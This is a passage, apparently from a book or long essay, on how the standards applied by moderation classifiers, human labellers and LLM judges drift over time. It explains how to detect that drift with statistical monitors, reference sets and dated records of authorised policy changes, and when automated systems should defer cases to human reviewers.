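### Learning a standard by applying it

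Judges may also change their standard because they learn what they want from the items they judge. The term for this, "criteria drift", comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine software practitioners used a tool for checking a language model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners graded some of its answers as good or bad, and the tool used their criteria and grades to build automatic checks.

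The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One who was unsure how to treat hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another knowingly gave a grade they disagreed with, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

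Hart's park council was in the same position, since it could not decide what it thought of toy cars before one arrived. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria permanently, because new answers would keep raising new questions. Their study can't confirm this because each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. It also had only nine volunteers, too few to show how common the problem is.

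*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows how such changes can mislead a team. Researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas and used it to choose new AI-written ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher in a second round of ratings, but an unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher in that round. After the researchers allowed for the raters' growing generosity, no lasting improvement remained.

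### Wider harms and changed people

Whole societies can move a boundary over decades. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argues that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice, have widened in two directions. They have spread outward to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" came to cover offices as well as schoolyards, and downward to milder cases, such as a single unkind remark. Lowering a classifier's threshold can mimic the downward spread, but a classifier trained only on schoolyard bullying would need new examples to recognise bullying in offices.

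Haslam considers such changes inevitable and often well meant, but worries that they turn ordinary experiences into illnesses and encourage people to see themselves as powerless victims. Levari's experiments suggest one possible explanation, that many people's concepts might widen as serious harm becomes rarer. But a shift within one laboratory session is weak evidence about a change over 50 years, which campaigners, courts and research on the effects of harm also influenced.

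The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way categories change the people they describe. American psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality much more often in the 1970s. Early patients had two or three personalities, but by Hacking's account the average was 17 within a decade. Patients had learned from therapists and television how someone with the disorder behaved, and some came to behave that way. Doctors then changed their description of the disorder to match. Better diagnosis could explain why doctors found more patients, but it explains less well why the average number of personalities grew.

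Farmers' weeding also changed barnyard grass, but people, unlike grass, can know how they are classified and respond to it. A teenager whose posts a platform keeps labelling as abusive might become more careful, or might join a forum where abuse is normal and start writing it. In the second case, the label would become more accurate, partly because the platform had applied it.

### Drift or revision?

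A boundary sometimes moves because people's moral understanding improves. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, gives the example of wife-beating, which people came to see as a violent crime. English law held that a husband generally could not be guilty of raping his wife until the House of Lords rejected this in 1991. A classifier trained on earlier court records would have preserved that rule. The same can happen with speech, when people who once put up with an insult persuade others that it is abuse.

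A boundary that moves for the better can look the same from the outside as one that moves by accident. A change is a revision if someone entitled to change the standard did so knowingly, and drift if not, whether or not the result is better. Meta's relaxation of its hateful conduct rules in January 2025 was a revision. It would have been drift if Meta's moderators had gradually become more lenient under the old rules.

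By this test, the participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues were mostly revising their criteria, because they owned the criteria and knew they were changing them. A hired annotator who did the same without telling anyone would be causing drift. A manager with full authority over a policy also causes drift by approving a model update without realising that it removes more satire.

Knowingly moving a boundary isn't enough either if you aren't entitled to move it. If +972 Magazine's account of Lavender is right, officers knew that they had broadened the meaning of "operative". But no army is entitled to make civil defence workers lawful targets by redefining a word.

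People can dispute who is entitled to move a boundary. After the 1991 ruling, two convicted husbands complained to the European Court of Human Rights that judges had changed the law after the fact, and lost in 1995. The test of entitlement hardly works for ordinary words, since nobody has authority over what "abuse" means. A platform can still decide whether its own rules should follow current usage.

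Moral learning may well begin as drift, because moderators who read insults all day can recognise a new kind of harm before the people who wrote the policy do. If they quietly follow their own judgement, users face a rule that nobody has announced, but if they silently apply the current rule, the company doesn't find out what they noticed. They could instead apply the current rule and report the cases where it seems wrong, so that whoever is responsible for the policy can decide whether to change it. If the rule changes, someone also has to relabel the old training examples, or the next classifier will be trained on a mixture of the two standards.

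## How can such movement be detected?

A social media platform flagged 2.0 per cent of its messages as abuse last year and 3.0 per cent this year. Its users may have become ruder, its new model may be stricter, or the people who label its training data may have changed their idea of abuse. To separate these explanations, the platform has to hold one factor fixed while another varies, which it can do in several ways.

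| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the mix of old and new messages | Changed messages | A changed model or standard |
| Track the share of wrong decisions | More errors, whatever the reason | The reason |
| Run the software again on a fixed set of old messages | A changed model, prompt or threshold | New kinds of message |
| Ask people to label the same old messages again | A changed human standard | New kinds of message |
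| Test pairs of cases that differ in one feature | Which feature gained or lost weight | Features nobody wrote a pair for |

### Have the messages changed?

The population stability index (PSI), a common tool in credit scoring, sorts items into categories and compares each category's share in two periods:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose the platform sorts its messages by how many swear words they contain.

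| Swear words | Last year | This year | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| One | 8% | 12% | 0.016 |
| Two or more | 2% | 3% | 0.004 |

The index is 0.023. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 indicates little change, 0.10 to 0.25 indicates moderate change, and anything above 0.25 calls for action. The platform would therefore ignore this result, even though the share of messages with two or more swear words has risen by half.

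Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because how large an index chance alone produces depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories. A better test is to multiply the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples, and look the result up in a chi-square table. With three categories, the result would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5 per cent of the time. If the platform sampled 200 messages from each year, the result is 2.3, which could easily be due to chance. If it sampled 10,000 from each, the result is about 116, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

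The index also breaks down when a category is empty in one of the samples. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that it then becomes infinite. A platform would have this problem whenever users invent a new slur, which is when the platform needs the index to work. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

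Other tests need no categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples on a number such as message length. It finds the largest gap between them in the share of items below a given value. If 40 per cent of last year's messages but 46 per cent of this year's have under 50 characters, the largest gap is at least six percentage points. With enough data, such tests detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026) cites a team that ran them on supply chain software and found every result highly statistically significant and none of practical importance.

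An overall test can also miss a change in a small, harmful part of the traffic. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older news comments and tested it on comments from 2017. The overall distance between the two sets of texts was 0.0775, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking someone's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the share that were toxic and that the classifier missed had risen by 1.23 points. The researchers chose all the alarm levels themselves, so a stricter overall level might have caught the change. Their more sensitive checks also relied on human labels, which a live platform may not have in time.

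No test of the messages alone can detect a change in which label is correct. Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans by altering the recorded outcomes and leaving the applicants' details unchanged. The readings from all four monitors stayed the same, which was inevitable because the monitors did not use the outcomes. The result is still a useful warning against treating stable readings as proof that nothing has changed. Fraudsters exploit the same limitation when they make their transactions look ordinary.

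### Has the error rate changed?

Two well-known methods track the classifier's errors instead. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) updates the error rate and a margin for chance after each decision, and records both when their sum is lowest. It gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the recorded rate by two recorded margins, and an alarm at three (Gama, 2013). For example, if the lowest sum came after 1,000 decisions with a 10 per cent error rate, the recorded margin is about 0.95 points. The warning then comes when the current sum reaches 11.9 per cent, and the alarm at 12.8 per cent.

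ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a list of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The list therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess in advance how fast change will come.

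Both methods can detect problems from almost any cause, including a change in which label is correct, but they don't identify the cause. They also need somebody to establish soon after each decision whether it was right. According to Solozobov, that takes 30 to 180 days in card fraud and 12 to 36 months in consumer lending. A moderator can label a post within minutes, but then the error rate depends on the moderator. If moderators grow stricter, an unchanged classifier will seem to miss more abuse, and engineers may retrain it to match a standard that nobody chose.

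### Has the software changed?

The simplest check on the software is to run it repeatedly on a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. Because the set is fixed, new kinds of message cannot affect the result. *Who Drifted* applied this check to "judges", language models that grade other software's answers. With 200 reference items, scored often, the method detected an unannounced change of model version in 60 of 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items, scored less often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

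How often a team tests also affects the risk of a false alarm. A 5 per cent risk is reasonable for a single test, but repeating the test after every new result creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm. In the same study, this common practice raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset in which nothing had changed. A method that limits the risk over the whole period raised one in 3 per cent of runs.

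A new version of a model can differ from the old one in several ways, and each calls for a different response. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen's new version was more lenient. Gemma's ranked the proposals in a noticeably different order, with lower scores for weak ones and higher scores for strong ones. Mistral's gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score as the old version had, but wrote a different explanation for each.

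If a new moderation model scored every post 0.05 higher, raising the threshold by 0.05 would restore the old decisions. If it ranked posts differently, no threshold could do that, and the platform would have to check the affected posts again. If it gave nearly every post the same score, the platform should not use it.

Changing the version replaced between 37 and 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent. Much of this was noise, since running the same version twice also produced different results. The change of version added 12 to 35 percentage points to that noise.

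Zhang and Yang suggest auditing a new judge with about 200 scoring requests before using it. They tried this on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and found the newer model stricter by 0.45 standard deviations. On a larger pool of proposals the shift was 0.73, so the small audit got the direction right but understated the size. The reference items also need to resemble the real work, since the collapse in Mistral's scores did not appear when the two versions reviewed computer code.

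### Has the standard changed?

Human moderators need the same check as software. Every few months, they can relabel a set of old posts under the same instructions, without seeing the earlier labels. The old posts should be mixed into the ordinary queue. Moderators' judgement can shift as severe abuse becomes rare, and a separate batch full of old, severe abuse might temporarily shift it back and hide the change.

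Suppose moderators labelled 200 of 1,000 posts as abuse in January and labelled 230 of the same 1,000 as abuse in December. The net increase of 30 may understate how many labels changed. Perhaps 50 posts gained the label and 20 lost it. If the moderators were merely inconsistent, about as many posts should have gained the label as lost it. A split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the moderators have probably become stricter.

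The posts that moved may show what the moderators have become stricter about, but paired cases test this directly. Each pair differs in one morally relevant feature. For example, in one post a man greets a friend with a slur, and in the other he uses the same words to a stranger who has asked him to stop. A moderator or model that follows a policy allowing reclaimed slurs should keep the first post and remove the second. If it kept only the first in January but removes both in June, its decisions no longer depend on the relationship between the two people, though the total share of flagged posts may be unchanged.

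A good set also includes pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as spelling or length, and so should get the same answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested language-model judges on both kinds of pair. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after an irrelevant edit but only 0.319 for changing it after a small edit that mattered, a weakness that testing only for consistency would have missed.

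Someone has to decide which features are relevant before writing the pairs, and that decision is part of setting the standard. An army that regarded civil defence workers as fighters would write no pair to distinguish the two. Reference items also age. A set from 2020 contains none of the slurs invented since, and its labels are out of date if the standard has changed for good reasons. *Who Drifted* recommends refreshing the set from time to time. It helps to keep some of the old items so that the old and new sets overlap.

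### Splitting the rise

The platform in the opening example can now break down its increase. It kept last year's model, along with its prompt and threshold, and runs it on this year's messages. The old model flags 2.4 per cent of them.

| | Last year's messages | This year's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| New model | not yet run | 3.0% |

Only the messages change along the top row, so they account for 0.4 of the extra percentage point. Only the model changes down the right-hand column, so it accounts for the other 0.6.

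The split can depend on the order of comparison. Suppose the new model flags 2.3 per cent of last year's messages. Changing the model first then attributes 0.3 points to the model and 0.7 to the messages, while changing the messages first attributes 0.6 to the model and 0.4 to the messages. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new model is more likely than the old one to flag something that has become more common, perhaps a new insult. Averaging them gives 0.45 points for the model and 0.55 for the messages, but this is only a convention, and reporting all four figures is more informative.

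Neither calculation shows whether the new model is better. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two moderation models examples of past decisions. The examples often changed how much one of the models, Laya, flagged without making it any better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. To find out whether a new model is better, people would have to examine the messages on which it and the old model disagree. In a million messages, the new model might flag 9,000 that the old one left alone and leave alone 3,000 that the old one flagged. That produces the same net rise of 0.6 percentage points as 6,000 new flags and no reversals.

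The platform must also have people relabel some of last year's messages to learn whether the standard moved. If people labelled 2.0 per cent of these messages abusive last year and label 2.5 per cent abusive now, the standard has become stricter. The new model may have learned that stricter standard from recent labels, so part of its 0.6 points may come from the people who labelled its training data. If the figure is still 2.0 per cent, the platform should look for another cause, such as a different threshold or a fault in the new model.

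The platform can do all this only if it has kept the old model and a fair sample of old messages, including those it removed. That can be difficult if an outside company runs the model and withdraws old versions, or if privacy law requires the platform to delete the messages.

### When mistakes leave no trace

Many false positives go unrecorded, so a measured error rate can be too low. A removed post gets no replies that might show it was a joke. A seedling killed by a sprayer never flowers, so the farmer doesn't learn that it was a rare pheasant's eye. If a platform wrongly removes 6,000 of 30,000 posts and 300 of their authors appeal and win, the error rate calculated from its records is 1 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

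Random audits are the most direct remedy. The image-sharing platform Pinterest measures every day how much of what its users view breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how software draws a random sample, a language model labels it, and people check some of the labels. The sample favours risky and widely seen posts, and the calculation corrects for this. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the rule, the company can detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5 per cent from one week to the next, such as a rise from 2.0 to about 2.1 per cent.

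Because violations are rare, a slight rise in the language model's false positives could look like a surge in abuse. When the measured violation rate jumps, Pinterest labels the same sample again and sends the most influential items to experts.

This audit covers only what users saw, so it cannot reveal posts that Pinterest removed by mistake before anyone viewed them. To find those, a company needs a separate sample of removed posts. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that checks short texts explaining why a customer might like a product. Each week people review about 300 of these texts, including some that the software dropped. The score the software must reach depends on how much the reviewers disagree with one another.

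A reviewer can often recognise a wrongly removed joke by reading it, but cannot tell from an advertisement whether a particular customer wanted it, or from a seedling how much it would have reduced the wheat harvest. To find out, the operator can skip the action for a small random sample and see what happens. A spam filter that hides a million messages a day could deliver 1,000 of them. If recipients reply to or save 40 of those, the filter is probably hiding at least 40,000 wanted messages a day. Similarly, a grower can leave a strip unsprayed, and a lender can approve a few applicants below its cut-off.

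Holding back is unacceptable when a missed case could seriously harm someone who never agreed to the experiment. A platform should not leave up a post that gives a woman's home address and urges readers to frighten her, just to find out whether they do. It should remove the post and have a person review the decision afterwards. Similarly, a grower shouldn't let Palmer amaranth go to seed beside a neighbour's field. Rangers who run a Felixer as a camera do hold back every shot for a while. They accept that some cats will kill native animals in the meantime, because the alternative is to poison other animals while the rangers learn.

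When software classes someone as a combatant, delaying a strike to gather more information may save a civilian, but it may also let a fighter attack. It would be a crime to run the reverse experiment by attacking a few people the software classed as civilians to see whether it was right.

Appeals cost less than audits and come from people who often know the context. But they come only from those who noticed the decision and had the patience to contest it, and they rarely reveal missed abuse. The share of successful appeals is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, but it is more useful as a warning sign. For example, if successful appeals about posts in Swahili double in the week after a model update, someone should review the Swahili posts.

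### The record of authorised changes

Suppose moderators on two platforms with identical data relabel 1,000 old posts and now call 230 of them abuse instead of 200. On one platform, the policy team decided in March that mocking someone's disability counts as abuse, and told the moderators. On the other, the moderators drifted to the same position without noticing. Every test would give the same result for both platforms, because the labels don't show who decided on the change or whether they knew they were making it. That information can only come from a dated record of authorised changes.

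*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine et al., 2026) reports that every label at Pinterest belongs to a particular version of the policy, which nobody can alter afterwards. When the policy changes, experts relabel the same reference set under the new version before the company changes its enforcement. Comparing the two sets of labels shows which items the revision moves, and in which direction. Pinterest then judges its moderators and models only against the new labels.

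The company runs two further checks for changes that no revision explains. It tests its language model on the newest reference items to see whether new content is causing errors. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an unchanged reference set, where any significant difference in the results points to a technical fault or a hidden change in the software.

With such a record, a platform can subtract the intended change in labels from the observed change. Suppose the experts' relabelling predicted that the March revision would raise the share of content labelled as abuse by 0.3 points, but the share in the moderators' labels rose by 0.5. The remaining 0.2 points need an explanation, as does any rise that began in January, before the revision.

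*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a moderation system in which the policy can change only through additions and corrections to a library of decided cases. If each entry included its date and approver, the library would also be a record of changes to the policy. A single new case could still affect many similar posts that its author never considered, so the platform would have to rerun its reference set after each addition.

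A record entry such as "Updated the model, 4 May" does not show that anyone agreed to remove more satire. A useful entry gives the old and new versions, the person who approved the change, the date it took effect and the measured effect on the reference items. The entry must predate the change, or a manager could later present drift as policy. Even then, it proves only that someone made a decision, not that they had the authority to make it.

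## When should the machine hand a case to a person?

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. The hospital software that ranked patients by cost deferred the middle of its ranking to doctors. An operator who can put a price on a reviewer's time can calculate where that middle should begin and end.

### The deferral band

The calculation goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. His papers of 1957 and 1970 studied how many errors a machine avoids by leaving some cases unanswered. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the field to these papers.

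The two-way threshold compares only acting and refraining. Chow's rule adds a third option, deferring to a human reviewer. Let p again be the probability that an item belongs to the category, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, refraining has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and deferring costs C_D whatever p is.

Deferring is cheaper than refraining when C_D < p × C_FN, which means p > C_D / C_FN. It is cheaper than acting when C_D < (1 − p) × C_FP, which means p < 1 − C_D / C_FP. The machine should therefore defer when

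C_D / C_FN < p < 1 − C_D / C_FP

Suppose hiding a legitimate post carries a loss of 100, leaving up an abusive one a loss of 10, and a review a loss of 2. The deferral band then runs from an estimated probability of abuse of 0.20 (2/10) to 0.98 (1 − 2/100).

| Probability that the post is abusive | Cost of hiding it | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of a review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
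| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | 2 | Leave it up |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | Review |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Review |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Hide it |

With the same costs, the two-way threshold is about 0.91, so software that couldn't defer would have hidden the post at 0.95. The choice between hiding and leaving up is hardest at 0.91, where each has an expected cost of about 9.1 units. If a review costs more than that, deferring is never the best option, so the band disappears.

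### Too few reviewers

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. A platform of that size can't review everything in a wide band, so it should start with the posts where review saves the most, those near the two-way threshold. It can do this by raising C_D until the number of deferred posts matches what the staff can review. In the example, raising C_D from 2 to 5 narrows the band to between 0.50 and 0.95.

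The first cases sent to people improve results the most. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated this and measured the results with F1, which reaches 1 only if a system finds every member of a category and flags nothing else. In one simulation, sending 20 per cent of cases to people allowed an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews added less and less. For their company's own software, which matches records that refer to the same person or thing, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3 per cent of cases reviewed. They calculated that figure from the software's scores, with no correct answers to check it against, and assumed that the scores were well calibrated and that reviewers never err.

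A fixed band also doesn't account for how busy the reviewers are. If a platform defers 500 posts an hour and eight reviewers can each handle 60, the backlog grows by 20 posts an hour. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that weighs the harm a review could prevent against the number of similar posts already waiting. The platform would review a borderline post on a quiet morning but decide an identical one automatically on election night. This uses reviewers' time efficiently, but it treats two users differently for a reason neither could know.

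### Reviewers who make mistakes

If reviewers are wrong at a rate of e, whatever the post, deferring costs

C_D + e × [p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_FP]

If reviewers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, then with the costs above, the band shrinks from 0.20–0.98 to about 0.48–0.97. Nearly all the change is at the lower end, where posts are probably legitimate and an extra review can do harm. The software would leave up a post with a score of 0.30, but sending it to a person creates a small risk that the person will wrongly hide it, at a cost of 100 units. If reviewers were wrong more than about 39 per cent of the time, the band would disappear.

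### Choosing by confidence or by who does better

In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence is above a set level. The method doesn't specify what happens to the cases it leaves unanswered. Engineers judge the system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its accuracy on those cases. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 messages right. If it declines to answer the 200 it is least confident about, and 60 of those would have been errors, it makes 40 errors on the remaining 800. Its coverage falls to 80 per cent and its accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent.

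A person will usually have to decide the cases a machine hands over, and may be no better at it than the machine. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of software that is poor at detecting a form of melanoma without pigment. Passing such cases to a doctor doesn't help if the doctor is even worse at detecting it. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the software also learns from the person's past decisions which cases they handle well. If a doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

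*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved that when all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free, the best rule is for the machine to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. A model that is 70 per cent sure should therefore keep a case that reviewers get right 60 per cent of the time. A model that is 95 per cent sure should hand over a case that reviewers get right 99 per cent of the time, perhaps because they can see the whole conversation and the model can't.

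Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can help to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, a simple classifier is given two groups of cases, and an expert is always right on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

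*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and a source of information to obtain for that expert. Suppose one moderator misjudges 10 per cent of slurs, and another misjudges 15 per cent but only 4 per cent after reading the earlier messages. If fetching those messages takes few resources, the second moderator is the better choice. The text alone is often not enough to judge a reclaimed slur, so choosing what the moderator sees could help more than a better confidence score.

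### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the operator takes labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, looks up the score the classifier gave to each correct label, and finds the level that at least 90 per cent of those scores reached, say 0.3. For a new post, the set includes every label that scores 0.3 or more. If a post scores 0.9 for "abusive" and 0.1 for "acceptable", the set contains only "abusive" and the software can act on it. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both labels, so the post goes to a person.

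The guarantee holds on average, for new items that resemble the examples. If 20 posts in 1,000 are abusive, the sets could leave out the correct label for all 20 and still contain it 98 per cent of the time. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, found this problem across 15 datasets on subjects such as card fraud, loan defaults and faults in lorries. With a target of 90 per cent, the standard method's sets contained the correct label for only 30.5 per cent of the rare cases on average. For the lorry faults, the figure was 0.8 per cent with one family of models.

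Setting a separate level for each category raised the average for rare cases to 92.2 per cent, but left 38.3 per cent of all cases without one definite answer. A version that also took costs into account reached 97.7 per cent and deferred 71.9 per cent of cases. At that rate, a platform with a million posts a day would need people to read about 719,000 of them.

### Certain about a divided question

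All these methods are designed to detect doubt about the label, which may be absent when people disagree about the standard. Suppose that 40 per cent of people would call a certain kind of joke abusive. A builder labels each example by the majority vote of a panel of randomly chosen annotators, then trains a perfectly calibrated classifier on those labels. Its score for such a joke is the chance that a panel would vote "abusive", which depends on the size of the panel.

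| Annotators per example | Score for the joke | Result with a band of 0.20–0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Review |
| 7 | 0.29 | Review |
| 25 | 0.15 | Leave it up automatically |
| 101 | 0.02 | Leave it up automatically |

The split in public opinion is the same in every row, but larger panels record the majority's view more reliably, which moves the joke out of the deferral band. A builder who pays for better labels may therefore send fewer morally contested cases to people. A conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers the label in the data, which here is the majority's.

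*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the required confidence is certain not to lower accuracy only if the system is never more accurate, on average, on cases near the bottom of the accepted range than on those above them. Whether this condition holds depends on why the system makes mistakes. Doku tested film recommendations, using the number of past ratings as the sign of confidence. This worked when the errors came from a lack of data. It failed when tastes had changed over time, because a long record of old ratings is a poor guide to what people like now. Raising the required confidence then lowered accuracy as often as declining cases at random did. With other signs of confidence, such as disagreement among several models, accuracy fell one or two times instead of three.

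Doku's experiments do not involve moral disagreement, but their lesson seems to apply there too. A score that measures confidence in the majority's answer is a poor guide to how many people reject that answer.

### Finding the contested cases

The most direct remedy is to predict how people's judgements will be split. The builder can train the model on the share of annotators who objected, rather than on the majority's label, or train it to predict each annotator's answer, as jury learning does. A joke that 40 per cent of people find abusive then gets a different score from one that 2 per cent do, and the operator can send a case to a person whenever the predicted share is between, say, 25 and 75 per cent.

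Deferring to a person when annotators disagree requires several annotators per example, drawn from the people whose disagreement matters. It also requires a threshold for how much disagreement is enough. Kumar and colleagues' raters were so rarely unanimous that deferring at any sign of disagreement would have sent 85 per cent of the comments to people. A split vote can also come from carelessness or a vague standard. The builder can check by asking the same annotators again some weeks later. If most repeat their answers, they probably hold different standards, and if many change them, they were probably unsure.

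Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer gives the right answer, but on a contested case a single reviewer only adds another opinion. Such cases should go to whoever has the authority to settle the standard, preferably in batches, so that one ruling can cover many similar posts.

Another remedy is to defer certain types of case whatever the score. A platform could send a person every post containing a reclaimed slur and every decision that would close an account. Lykouris and Weng argue that type also matters because cases with the same average harm can vary by different amounts. Suppose half the posts of one type do one unit of harm each and the other half do one unit of good. Without review, the platform loses an average of half a unit per post whether it keeps them all or removes them all. Suppose 10 per cent of another type do 20 units of harm each and 90 per cent do 10 units of good. These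 posts are clearly worth keeping on average, so a rule that reviews only borderline types would skip them. But keeping them all loses an average of two units per post, so reviewing one prevents four times as much loss as reviewing a post of the first type.

Whoever writes the list of case types will leave out controversies that nobody has noticed yet. The software also has to recognise the type, which is another classification with its own errors, such as a list of slurs missing a new spelling.

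Deferring on unfamiliar inputs covers part of that gap. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. It draws a boundary around the points that an expert has given the same label. If a new text falls inside one of these regions, the system applies that region's label. Otherwise, it asks the expert. They prove that the system never makes a mistake if the expert is consistent and the true region for each label has no holes or dents.

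Those conditions are hard to meet for slurs, since a greeting and an insult may use nearly the same words and lie close together. The cautious version also needs an enormous number of examples when each point has many coordinates, as in modern language models, so Réveillard and colleagues offer an adjustable version that guesses more often. Both versions should detect a new kind of insult, but they would not detect that people disagree about a familiar one, because the system treats the expert's answer as correct.

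### Who benefits when the machine abstains?

Abstaining can raise average accuracy and still leave some groups worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts. In each, classifiers had learned a shortcut that works for most cases and fails for some. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

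On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifiers declined more cases. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose less, and sometimes fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of all cases raised that group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent and the next-lowest group's from 77 to 95, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to classify hair colour, the lowest-scoring group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases.

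This happens because a shortcut produces confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right about 60 of 100 people in a group and wrong about 40. If it has low confidence in 30 of its correct answers but only 10 of its wrong ones, handing those 40 cases to reviewers leaves it with 30 right and 30 wrong. Its accuracy on the cases it still decides in that group falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Reviewers may decide their 40 cases well, but they never see the 30 confident mistakes.

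Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy: a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model performs worst on. Once the groups had similar accuracy before any abstaining, abstaining helped them all at similar rates. The method requires each person's group during training, which a platform may not know and perhaps shouldn't ask. Deferring by type requires less information. A hospital that knew about the shortcut could send every X-ray without a chest tube to a radiologist.

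### While the case waits

A deferred case still has to be handled somehow until a person reviews it. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the machine makes a first decision on every post, and that decision stands until a reviewer reverses it. The harm from a mistake builds up as long as people would be reading the post.

The default applied while a case awaits review can determine whether deferring is worthwhile. Suppose the costs of 100 and 10 for the post with a score of 0.50 build up evenly over ten days of readership, and a review takes two days. Leaving the post up during the review adds an expected cost of 1 unit, for a total of 3. Hiding it adds 10, for a total of 12. Leaving it up for good, with no review, would cost only 5, so a platform that hides every post awaiting review would do better to leave this one up without reviewing it.

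Some errors do their harm all at once. A Felixer can often wait for a cat's next visit, but it can't take back the poison. A weeding robot can leave a doubtful seedling until its next pass, which only gives the seedling a few more days to grow. In both cases waiting does little harm compared with a wrong action, so the default should be to do nothing. The law of war already sets this default for people whose status is in doubt. A platform also has options between hiding a post and leaving it alone, such as showing it with a warning or not recommending it to strangers.

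The default becomes the final decision if the review comes too late. Lykouris and Weng describe an extreme case in which there are enough reviewers for every post, but all the posts arrive early and the reviewers become available only after people have stopped reading them. For example, if a platform hides the announcement of a Saturday march and a moderator approves it on Monday, the platform's records will show a corrected mistake even though nobody saw the announcement in time.

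## Does handing over to a person work in practice?

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer along with the case, and many experiments have found that they repeat its errors. Psychologists call this automation bias. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer they could have caught, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The rule for when to defer doesn't account for this, because it treats a reviewer's mistakes as unrelated to the machine's.

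### Following wrong advice

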